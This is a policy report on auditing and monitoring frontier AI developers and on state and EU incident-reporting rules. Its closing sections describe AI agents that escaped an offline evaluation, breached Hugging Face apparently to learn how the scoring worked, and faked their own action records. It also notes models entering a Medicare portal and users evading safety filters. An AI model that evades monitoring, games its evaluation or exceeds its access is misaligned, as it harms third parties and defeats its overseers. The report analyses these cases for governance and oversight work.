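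Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The department also has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale expects, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), that it will enforce its laws more aggressively in general. Local Law 144's first years are therefore better evidence about an audit duty that nobody enforced than about audits themselves.

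Illinois has avoided part of the problem, because anyone will be able to compare the state's list of large frontier developers with the published audits and ask about any that are missing. Null compliance remains possible only for developers that aren't on the list. Employers in New York could decide whether to have an audit but often couldn't choose what it measured. Registered developers in Illinois will have less say over whether they are audited and more over what the audit covers, because they write the framework that the auditor checks.

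### Large platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in force for the largest platforms since 2023, is the closest in form to the Illinois duty. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative on each duty in the act. A platform that receives recommendations has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't, a step Illinois doesn't require.

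The first reports appeared in late November 2024 and covered services such as Facebook, Google Search, TikTok and X. Large accounting firms did much of the work. Although the platforms chose and paid their own auditors, most reports found that the platform had fallen short on at least one duty. The failures were often specific, such as missing information in a notice to users or an incomplete archive of advertisements.

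Auditors had more trouble with the duties most relevant to AI. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess "systemic risks", for example to elections or children's health, and to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, but it doesn't say how effective a measure must be. Auditors often relied on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had supplied, and they could more easily confirm that a platform had assessed a risk than that it had reduced it. Several also declined to give a conclusion on the most disputed duties, which the European Commission was already investigating.

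Daphne Keller, a platform law specialist at Stanford, warned in 2024 that regimes of this kind reward whatever auditors can count. A platform can measure how quickly it answers complaints more easily than whether its answers were right. Keller was concerned with decisions about speech, but her warning applies equally to procedural audits of AI developers.

It isn't clear how much the audits have helped the regulator. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for its misleading verification badge, flaws in its advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened that case two years earlier, before any audit report existed, so the audits can't have prompted it. There is also no group of similar platforms without audits to compare against, so nobody can tell how much the audits have changed the platforms' behavior.

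The EU arrangement has one clear advantage over the Illinois act, under which officials will receive a redacted report. In the EU, a platform may remove confidential passages from the version it publishes, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and to its national regulator.

### Financial auditors after Enron

Financial auditing has the longest record, including the best-known failure. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other services.

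Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB registers auditors, sets standards, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Three former heads of the SEC argued for making companies change audit firms regularly, as Duflo and colleagues recount, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, though a committee of the company's board of directors now hires them instead of the managers.

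Some of the best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Several governments refused to let American inspectors in, so some of these companies' auditors could be inspected and others could not, though all worked under the same standards. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The comparison is weaker than the one in the Gujarat study because countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways. But it separates the effect of possible inspection from the effects of the other 2002 reforms, while the Gujarat study tested four changes together and could not separate their effects.

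However, inspection has not made auditors reliable. The board's staff found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for her opinion, not that the accounts were wrong, and inspectors pick risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. But these auditors fell short despite having detailed accounting rules, decades of practice and a well-funded inspector, and the first auditors of AI developers will have no equivalent.

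*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would need far fewer inspectors than the PCAOB because it would oversee far fewer audits, but it would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists as the auditors and developers.

### What made the audits useful

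| Audit regime | Criteria | Who chooses the auditor | Who checks the auditor | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Numerical pollution limits | The researchers, at random | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings | The pollution control board |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Clear calculation, unclear coverage | The employer | No dedicated body | The public, if the employer publishes |
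| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Clear for some duties, vague on systemic risk | The platform | No dedicated body | The Commission, in full |
| US financial audits | Detailed accounting rules | A committee of the company's board | The PCAOB | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Mostly the developer's own framework | The developer | No dedicated body | State officials and the public, with redactions |

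Clear criteria are what matter most in checking an auditor's work. The researchers in Gujarat could prove that auditors were lying because there was a legal limit and a second measurement. No one could have done the same with the European audits of systemic risk, where a lenient auditor and a strict one could both defend their conclusions. If Illinois does only one thing before 2028, it could get developers to write precise frameworks, which would make the other safeguards easier to add later.

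Having someone other than the audited company choose the auditor seems valuable but not indispensable. Gujarat's old system shows that audits can fail badly when the company chooses and nobody checks the auditor's work, but the European auditors reported failures by companies that were paying them. Accounting firms have reputations to protect, which a small pollution auditor may not. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but add that recent American history suggests such markets still need oversight. Inspections would also be easier to introduce than random assignment, which developers would resist and which is awkward when few auditors are qualified.

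Audits help only if somebody acts on the reports. Before the experiment, Gujarat's board barely read its audits because it assumed they were false, which gave auditors even less reason to tell the truth. In New York City, the responsible department missed most of the possible violations that the comptroller found. An Illinois official who receives a report of a material deviation will need enough technical knowledge to see that it is serious, and developers will have to believe that the official may act on it.

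### Why AI will be harder to judge

Even if Illinois copied the best features of all four regimes, it would have trouble finding out whether they worked. The Gujarat experiment had hundreds of factories to compare, while Illinois would have perhaps ten covered developers. A researcher who gave five of them a stricter audit could easily mistake one company's change of management for the effect of the audit.

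Frontier models also change faster than a factory's boiler or a company's accounting system. Even if the first auditor was careful, a second team that repeated an evaluation a month later might get a different score because the developer had updated the model. A fair comparison would require the developer to keep a copy of the exact version the auditor tested, along with its filters and tools.

The rarity of the worst harms is the largest obstacle. The researchers in Gujarat collected 2,953 pollution samples from 408 factories after the last audits. By contrast, suppose the chance that a frontier model causes a catastrophe is 2% a year and that good audits halve it. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe would be

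0.98^20 ≈ 67% without audits and 0.99^20 ≈ 82% with them.

Twenty quiet years would thus be likely either way and would say little about the audits.

Researchers will have to study events more frequent than catastrophes. They could count releases without a signed review, accounts left open after an employee leaves, or the days a company takes to fix a weakness. They could also randomize within companies. If a developer has 12 releases a year, the state could pick six at random for an extra check and compare how often staff followed the procedure in each group. However, staff who learned from one check might also follow the procedure more closely in the next release. Such a study could show that audits make companies follow their own rules more often, but people would still have to judge whether those rules prevent catastrophes.

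## What developers must watch after a model is released

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether safety rules work, but blocked attacks, broken safeguards and near misses are common. A developer can learn from these events only if it collects the right records after release and somebody acts on them. The EU expects providers of models with systemic risk to do both as part of managing risk, while the US state laws mostly leave this to the developer's own safety framework.

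### The monitoring chain

Monitoring takes six steps. The developer chooses signals, collects the data, detects a change, investigates the cause, reassesses the risk and acts on the result.

Suppose the large laboratory from the earlier examples releases a model that crossed its threshold for biological weapons, along with a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The laboratory chooses to track how often the filter blocks questions about making viruses more infectious, using the filter's log. In the first month, the filter blocks about 40 requests per million conversations. In the sixth week, the figure drops to 12, although people are discussing biology with the model as much as before.

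The drop looks like good news, and a company that alerted its staff only to increases would miss the problem. An investigator runs a slower, stricter filter over a sample of the conversations the first filter let through. She finds dozens of users sending the same odd phrasing, which somebody had posted on a forum. The laboratory's risk assessment had assumed the first filter would stop most novices, so the laboratory must redo it without that assumption. It might then block the phrasing, suspend accounts, limit biology questions to verified researchers or withdraw the model.

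A failure at any step can make the rest useless. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only

0.9^6 ≈ 53%

of the time. Software can do much of the collecting and detecting. The later steps need people with time and authority.

Detection is difficult because serious misuse is rare. Suppose users have 100 million conversations a day, and one in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. A filter that catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations will produce 90 correct alerts a day and about 100,000 false ones. If a second filter keeps 95% of the correct alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 86 correct and 1,000 false alerts remain. A team of investigators can handle that many alerts, roughly one in 13 of which is real, but the two filters miss 14 or 15 attempts every day.

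### What to watch and who holds the data

The developer often doesn't have the data it needs. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish the company that develops a model from the host that runs it on its servers and the application developer that builds a product on it. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT, but Mistral's model Mistral Large runs on Microsoft's servers, and the language-learning company Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4.

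| Signal | Example of a change | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Usage patterns | Hospitals start using a general assistant to sort patients | Hosts know the volume; application developers know the purpose |
| Attempts at misuse | Several accounts ask for parts of the same malicious program | The host, in its logs and filters; some traces appear on public forums |
| Safeguard failures | A new phrasing gets past a filter | The developer, outside researchers and the users who found it |
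| Behavior of agents with tools | An agent uses a password that nobody gave it | The company running the agent and the owner of the system it enters |
| New capabilities from updates or tools | With a browser, a model can carry out an attack it could only describe | The developer for its own changes; application developers for tools they add |
| Reports from users and researchers | Ten patients describe the same dangerous advice | Whoever runs the complaint channel, often the application developer |
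| Effects outside the product | Losses from fraud rise sharply | Police, banks, hospitals and statistical agencies |

A developer that hosts its own model can see most of the first three signals, but much less of what happens after an answer leaves its servers, which is when the harm occurs.

Agents can falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, so monitoring software should keep its record of their actions on a system the agents can't change. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the developer may be the only one able to read it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports that some researchers expect developers will have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly weaker model, to keep agents' reasoning useful for monitoring.

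Reports from outside can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend systems for reporting adverse events partly for this reason in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They class them as passive monitoring because the organization collecting the reports waits for others to notice harm and come forward. The reports can also be unrepresentative. A participant in a workshop run by Rao and colleagues warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

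Some harms are never reported. If an assistant's advice makes thousands of people slightly worse at managing their diabetes, patients and doctors may not connect any of the bad results with the assistant. Only someone who compared health records with data on the assistant's use would be likely to find the pattern.

### What the EU Code asks for

The Code of Practice, unlike the AI Act, sets out in detail how providers should monitor their models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to monitoring their models after release to check whether the risk could have become unacceptable and whether their reports to the Commission's AI Office are still accurate.

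Before release, a signatory writes a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The laboratory in the example could state that its reasoning fails if a known phrasing defeats the biology filter in more than 5% of attempts. Its monitoring team would then know what to measure and when to reopen the assessment, and the laboratory would have set the limit before a successful product gave it a reason to choose a higher one.

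The Code lists 11 examples of monitoring methods, including collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, searching malware and public forums for signs of use, logging inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and reading the hidden reasoning of closed models. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use every method. If they provide products built on their own model, they must monitor the model inside those products too.

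The results feed directly into the risk assessment. Signatories also run lighter tests at points they set in advance, for example when a model gets new tools or more users. They must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Possible grounds include:

- more training or computing power that changes what the model can do;
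- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss, including one that involves a similar model;
- better testing methods, or evidence that the earlier tests were misleading.

Before releasing a change that would trigger a report update, the signatory must complete a full new risk assessment. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model is as safe as a suitable reference model. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary and add safeguards before going ahead.

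The Code also requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning the two produce. The version with the fewest safeguards shows what users could get if the filters failed. Signatories can't train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

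On paper, these terms protect evaluators better than some of the agreements described earlier. But they give evaluators access to a model, not to the company's staff or decision records. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, and the signatory writes the selection criteria. The Code also exempts models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

### A voluntary code beside a binding act

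Developers that don't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance by other appropriate methods. Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025, so it must convince the Commission by other means that it is managing the risks of any model with systemic risk it offers in the EU.

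The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its legal obligations. If a signatory monitored its model by every listed method but ignored the warnings, the Commission could still conclude that the signatory had failed to mitigate the risk. A signatory that skips a measure doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its simplest way of showing compliance.

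### Why Article 72 is a different duty

Article 72 of the EU AI Act also requires post-market monitoring, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such. If a software company uses another company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the software company has to monitor the tool. The model's developer doesn't take on this duty merely by supplying the model.

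Under Recital 155, monitoring should let providers learn from how people use a system and correct faults in time, which matters especially when the system keeps learning after release. Where relevant, providers should also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. Monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement users.

According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the 2026 Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, delayed the EU's high-risk duties. They will now start on December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 72 depends on the high-risk classification, so it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

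### What the US state laws require instead

The laws in California, New York and Illinois require several things that are hard to do without monitoring how people use a model, though they don't impose a general duty to monitor. A large frontier developer must keep its safety framework up to date and describe in it how the company identifies critical safety incidents. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified model. In Illinois, that report must include a way to contact the developer, which could serve as a basic channel for complaints.

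The states require a new report in fewer situations than the EU does. If hospitals start using an unchanged model for emergency decisions, a signatory of the EU Code may have to reassess the risk because the use has changed. Illinois doesn't require a new transparency report in that case, because nobody has modified the model.

A developer can still create a legal duty to monitor by promising to do so in its framework. If the framework says that staff will review every alert about biological weapons within 24 hours, California law already requires the developer to keep that promise, and Illinois law will from 2028. An auditor in Illinois could then check the alert records.

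The Illinois General Assembly adds a duty that covers models before anyone outside the company uses them. Large frontier developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. New York and California have similar duties, and California's law is in force.

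The act doesn't specify what a summary must contain or require a developer to attach the underlying records. It requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that made none might have nothing to send. Illinois won't require frameworks to cover internal use until 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect. California's framework requirement should reduce this gap for developers that operate in both states.

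Three months is a long time between reports on agents. OpenAI's agents began using unsanctioned message boards in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July. A summary written at the end of June could have warned officials about the boards, but only if staff had noticed them and recognized the risk. Such summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether California received a warning. For internal use, monthly summaries and an immediate update after any sign that agents were evading controls would be more useful than a fixed quarterly report.

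### What developers publish about their monitoring

Developers publish some of what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have released studies of how people use their chatbots and accounts of misuse that led them to ban users. OpenAI also describes a failure in its own operations in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack.

These publications show that monitoring catches some problems, but not how many it misses. Outsiders reading about ten banned groups of hackers can't tell whether the company missed ten others or 1,000. They also usually can't see which products and customers the monitoring covered, how many alerts the staff left unread, or how long a group had been active before the company noticed. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little public information on how developers respond when users break their rules.

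Developers could estimate what they miss by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 80 accounts that misused a model in one month. An outside team searches the same records in a different way and finds 50, of which 20 are also on the company's list. The company therefore found 20 of the outside team's 50, or 40%. If that share holds for all misuse, the total is about

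80 ÷ 0.4 = 200 accounts,

and the company missed 120 of them. The true number is probably higher, because both searches will tend to find the careless users. Even a rough estimate of this kind would tell a regulator more than another list of successful bans.

Outside checks of developers' monitoring are only beginning, and neither METR nor Apollo Research has yet reported on OpenAI's. For now, readers mostly have to rely on developers' own accounts of how well their monitoring works.

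### Linking use to harm

A list of incidents can mislead even if every report is accurate. Suppose law firms report 30 cases of seriously wrong advice from a model and hospitals report 12. If the law firms sent 50 million requests and the hospitals sent two million, the rates are

30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 per million and 12 ÷ 2 = 6 per million.

The problem is ten times as common in hospitals, but law firms report it more often, so someone who counted only the reports would start with the law firms. The host has the request counts, and the hospitals know about the harm.

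Stein and colleagues therefore propose "interconnected monitoring", which would combine data on where companies have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Governments would then connect the findings to particular safeguards. In this example, officials could ask the developer to test medical advice first and the hospitals to check certain answers until the developer had fixed the problem.

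The proposal includes an initial list of figures governments could request. Hosts would report the total volume of use, its breakdown by industry and region, and how long their services were unavailable. Application developers would report what people use their products for and how much the AI relies on tools such as web browsers. Most of these figures describe groups of users, so officials wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations.

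Stein and colleagues want governments to lead because companies have little reason to share such data and outside researchers can't obtain much of it. Officials could begin by collecting public reports of harm and asking companies to volunteer figures. But the most cooperative companies would then supply most of the information, which could make their products look more dangerous than their competitors'. Compulsory surveys would avoid this. UK law already lets the country's statistics office require businesses to answer such surveys.

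The case for this proposal rests partly on experience in other fields. Medical incident reporting has worked best when hospitals connected reports to standard corrective steps. Accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. These examples suggest that collecting data helps most when an institution can act on it. They don't show that the same scheme would work for AI, and nobody has tested the full proposal.

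Disclosing how much each industry uses a model could show competitors where to find customers, and disclosing details of misuse could help attackers. But if everything is kept secret, officials might protect a company's business at the expense of public safety. Governments could publish broad totals and share the details only with the people who need them to reduce a risk.

### NIST's account of an immature field

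The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been more cautious. Its March 2026 report, by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

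The report mainly records where practice is weak. It creates no duties and recommends no standard method. Participants said they lacked trusted guidelines and often didn't know what to measure. Even with a good measure, a developer may not have correct answers to compare a model's output with, or a baseline for detecting worse performance. Companies that run a model on many servers may struggle to combine their logs.

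Workshop participants also left open who should monitor the systems and who should fix the problems found. They put relatively more emphasis on how people interact with the systems, while the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed focused more on security. This difference suggests that published methods may not match what companies and agencies need most.

NIST limited its report to AI systems and the components they interact with directly, whereas Stein and colleagues also want to track AI's effects on society. The narrower approach is a better basis for a developer's legal duties, since a developer can fairly be held responsible for its own filters and logs. A government is better placed to compare those logs with hospital records or crime figures. A law that made the developer responsible for that comparison too would require it to collect data it has no right to see.

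### Privacy and contracts that forbid keeping data

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and they expect those conversations to stay private. If a developer stored every conversation and let many employees search them, the monitoring itself would threaten users' privacy.

One proposed answer is to analyze conversations in groups. Anthropic's tool Clio uses a model to summarize conversations and group similar ones, so that staff can study general patterns without reading each conversation. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers acknowledge that more privacy leaves less detail and that the tool can't establish for certain why someone made a request. Group analysis is also poorly suited to finding a single person who wants to build a weapon, because a tool that hides small groups to protect privacy would hide that person too. Developers need a separate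 filter for such requests, with strict rules on who may read a flagged conversation.

Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations. This lets users choose whether to share and has produced useful public datasets, but people who use models to commit crimes are unlikely to donate theirs.

Monitoring is harder under zero-retention contracts, in which the developer agrees not to keep a business customer's requests or the model's answers. The developer can still filter requests as it processes them, but once it deletes the text, investigators have nothing to read. An attacker could also split a forbidden task into ten harmless-looking requests, and the developer would have no history connecting them.

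A workable compromise would let the developer keep a brief record of each serious alert, with details such as the time, the customer and the kind of danger, while the customer stores the full text for a limited period. The contract would require the customer to preserve the relevant conversations after such an alert and help investigate. The developer would have to negotiate these terms before an incident. It should also refuse zero retention for its most dangerous capabilities unless the customer can monitor their use itself.

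### Downstream companies that hold the logs

When a hospital uses a chatbot that another firm built on a developer's model, the developer may see only the requests the firm sends. It may not know that the user is a nurse, that the chatbot adds patient records to each request, or that someone followed its advice. The EU Code allows for this limit by requiring signatories to document how others have built their models into systems only as far as the signatories know.

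To make it easier for information to get back to developers, the Code requires signatories to tell downstream companies, users and others how they can report serious incidents. A developer can go further and make reporting a condition of its contracts. The firm in the example could agree to keep logs for six months, report certain failures and tell the developer before it gives the model a new tool.

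Contracts work less well when a customer fears losing access to the model if it reports a problem, or when the developer would rather not know. Stein and colleagues would therefore let governments request data directly from hosts and application developers. For agents, they also support identifiers that show which developer is accountable. Rao and colleagues warn that even an identifier without a name could reveal who a user is if combined with the times and details of an agent's actions. Such identifiers would need the same access rules as conversation logs.

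### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to monitor how the model is used. Many customers run open-weight models on the servers of large cloud companies, which can still measure use and, within their privacy commitments, look for misuse. But a person who runs the model on their own computer leaves no log with the developer or a cloud company, and can remove the safeguards without anyone noticing.

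The developer can still search forums, software repositories and known malware for traces of its model, as the Code suggests. It can also test modified versions that others publish and invite users to report problems. Watermarks in a model's output may help identify its source, but people can often remove them from text. All these methods mainly find users who make their work public.

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can switch it off for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning or a safer version, but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

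The most promising answer is to do more before publishing the weights. The European Commission lists staged access among its examples of safety measures. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, watch how people use and attack it for some months, and then decide whether to release the weights. During that time, testers should retrain copies to see how easily this removes the safeguards, because users will be able to do the same after release. Staged access delays the benefits of open models for researchers and small firms. The delay is easiest to justify for a model with a new dangerous capability, and hard to justify for one that adds nothing to what people can already download.

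## Reporting serious incidents to governments

Developers must tell governments some of what they learn by monitoring their models. The duty to report serious incidents already applies in the EU and California, and it begins in New York and Illinois in January 2027. But the state laws define these incidents narrowly, so they may not cover two cases from 2026 in which OpenAI's models got into other organizations' systems.

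Gailmard and colleagues compared American systems for reporting harm from medicines, vehicles, aircraft and software. Designers of such systems must decide which events should be reported, who reports them, how soon and with what information, who may see the reports, and how to penalize failure to report or protect people who do report.

### Who reports, to whom and with what content

In California and Illinois, every frontier developer must report serious incidents, including those whose revenue is too low for the heavier duties. Members of the public may also report, though Illinois officials can choose whether to review these reports. The acts don't require anyone else to report, so a cloud company that hosts a model, or a hospital whose network an agent enters, has no duty under them even if it knows more about an incident than the developer does.

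In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In Illinois, they go to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can also sue the developer for penalties.

An Illinois report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. It doesn't have to identify the victims, explain the cause or state whether the developer has stopped the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more later, but doesn't have to.

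Signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must tell the Commission's AI Office much more. They must describe the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved and their response, and they must analyze the root cause. They must also report any related near misses their monitoring has found. Because a developer rarely knows all this at first, the Code lets it send a first report with what it knows. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

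Little of what developers report reaches the public. Illinois exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that California does too. In both states, officials will give the governor and legislature an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. The first Illinois summary is due in January 2029, two years after reporting starts. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few developers. For example, a summary that mentioned an attack by hundreds of AI agents would reveal whose agents they were.

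Neither state's act requires the developer to tell the victim, though an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had notified organizations affected by its models' behavior, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

California and Illinois could also stop receiving some reports. A developer can comply through an officially recognized federal rule instead of state law, and neither state requires that rule to include reporting to it.

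### Deadlines and when the clock starts

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; applies from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
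| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; applies from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| California and Illinois, imminent danger | As above for each state | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
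| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | As above |

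The deadlines in the Code start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The AI Act, which binds providers whether or not they sign the Code, requires them to report "without undue delay".

The event that starts a reporting period can matter as much as the length of the period. Suppose a monitoring alert goes off on a Monday. By Wednesday, an investigator has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and she confirms it the following Monday. In Illinois, the report would be due on the Saturday of that first week, three days after she formed that belief. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when she confirmed it, which would put the deadline about three weeks after the alert.

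Accounts of California's rule differ on when the 15-day reporting deadline starts running. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee counted from the incident, while the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counts from its discovery, as the act does. Counting from discovery is fairer, because developers can't report incidents they don't know about. But it gives a developer that monitors its models poorly more time than one that notices problems early.

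Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The system's provider must report to the national market surveillance authority, usually within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines are similar to the Code's. But like the monitoring duty in Article 72, this duty doesn't fall on the model's developer as such, and it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

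### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The Illinois General Assembly counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, and California's definition is the same:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if somebody dies or suffers a physical injury as a result;
2. harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has materialized;
3. loss of control over a frontier model, if this kills or physically injures somebody;
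4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report under the other three categories. The EU Code would require a signatory to report the same theft within five days.

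The wording also weakens the 24-hour rule. That rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must first be one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and enters a hospital's network, where it could switch off equipment that keeps patients alive. Unless the model also deceived its developer, on a literal reading this would become a critical safety incident only when a patient was injured, and the 24-hour duty would not begin until then. A court might read the rule more broadly, and any responsible company would call the hospital at once, but lawmakers could easily fix the wording.

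### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment meant to be offline. About 1,200 of its agents exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Agents reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the agents' behavior for METR, concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers.

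Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".

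Whether the attack was a critical safety incident depends on how that term is defined. The answer here is this report's reading of the definition, not a ruling by a court or agency. California's act was already in force in July, but the Illinois act was not.

The categories for model weights and for loss of control both require a death or injury, and nobody has reported one from the attack. Neither category therefore applies, even though the agents plainly escaped OpenAI's control.

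The category for catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the incident. The act's definition of that risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which describes what the agents did. However, the risk must also meet the act's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. On the most natural reading, such a risk materializes only when harm on that scale occurs. A broader reading would count any harm from an unsupervised cyberattack, but it would leave the threshold with little effect. Illinois also excludes a fall in a company's share value from property damage.

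Only deception remains, and its first condition is that the model be a frontier model. The unreleased research model behind most of the attack was very probably trained with more than 10^26 operations, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published the model's training compute.

The model must also have deceived *its developer*, so tricking Hugging Face's servers doesn't count. The unauthorized message board is weak evidence of deception, because breaking a rule isn't the same as hiding it. The transcripts provide stronger evidence, because they show agents faking parts of their own records so that they seemed to have run a different command. The condition is met if agents did this to get past OpenAI's monitoring, but it may not be if they had some other purpose.

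The exclusion for evaluations applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to escape its controls. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The company could reply that a hacking test invites agents to exploit any weakness they find, including weaknesses in the test environment. That reply would be more convincing if OpenAI's plans, written before the test, mentioned escape attempts. It would not help with the message boards that agents had used in training since May, because training is not an evaluation.

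Finally, the deception has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, though no catastrophe has to occur. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on a real company without human direction seem like good evidence of greater risk, especially when the target supplies software and models to many other companies. OpenAI could argue that an attempt to learn about a scoring program is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

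The deception category probably covers the attack, but a developer's lawyers could conclude otherwise in good faith. If it does, California's 15-day deadline, counted from July 20, would have been August 4. Under the Illinois rule, OpenAI would have had until July 23. Because reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The other case began in June 2026, when OpenAI's models accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it on September 10.

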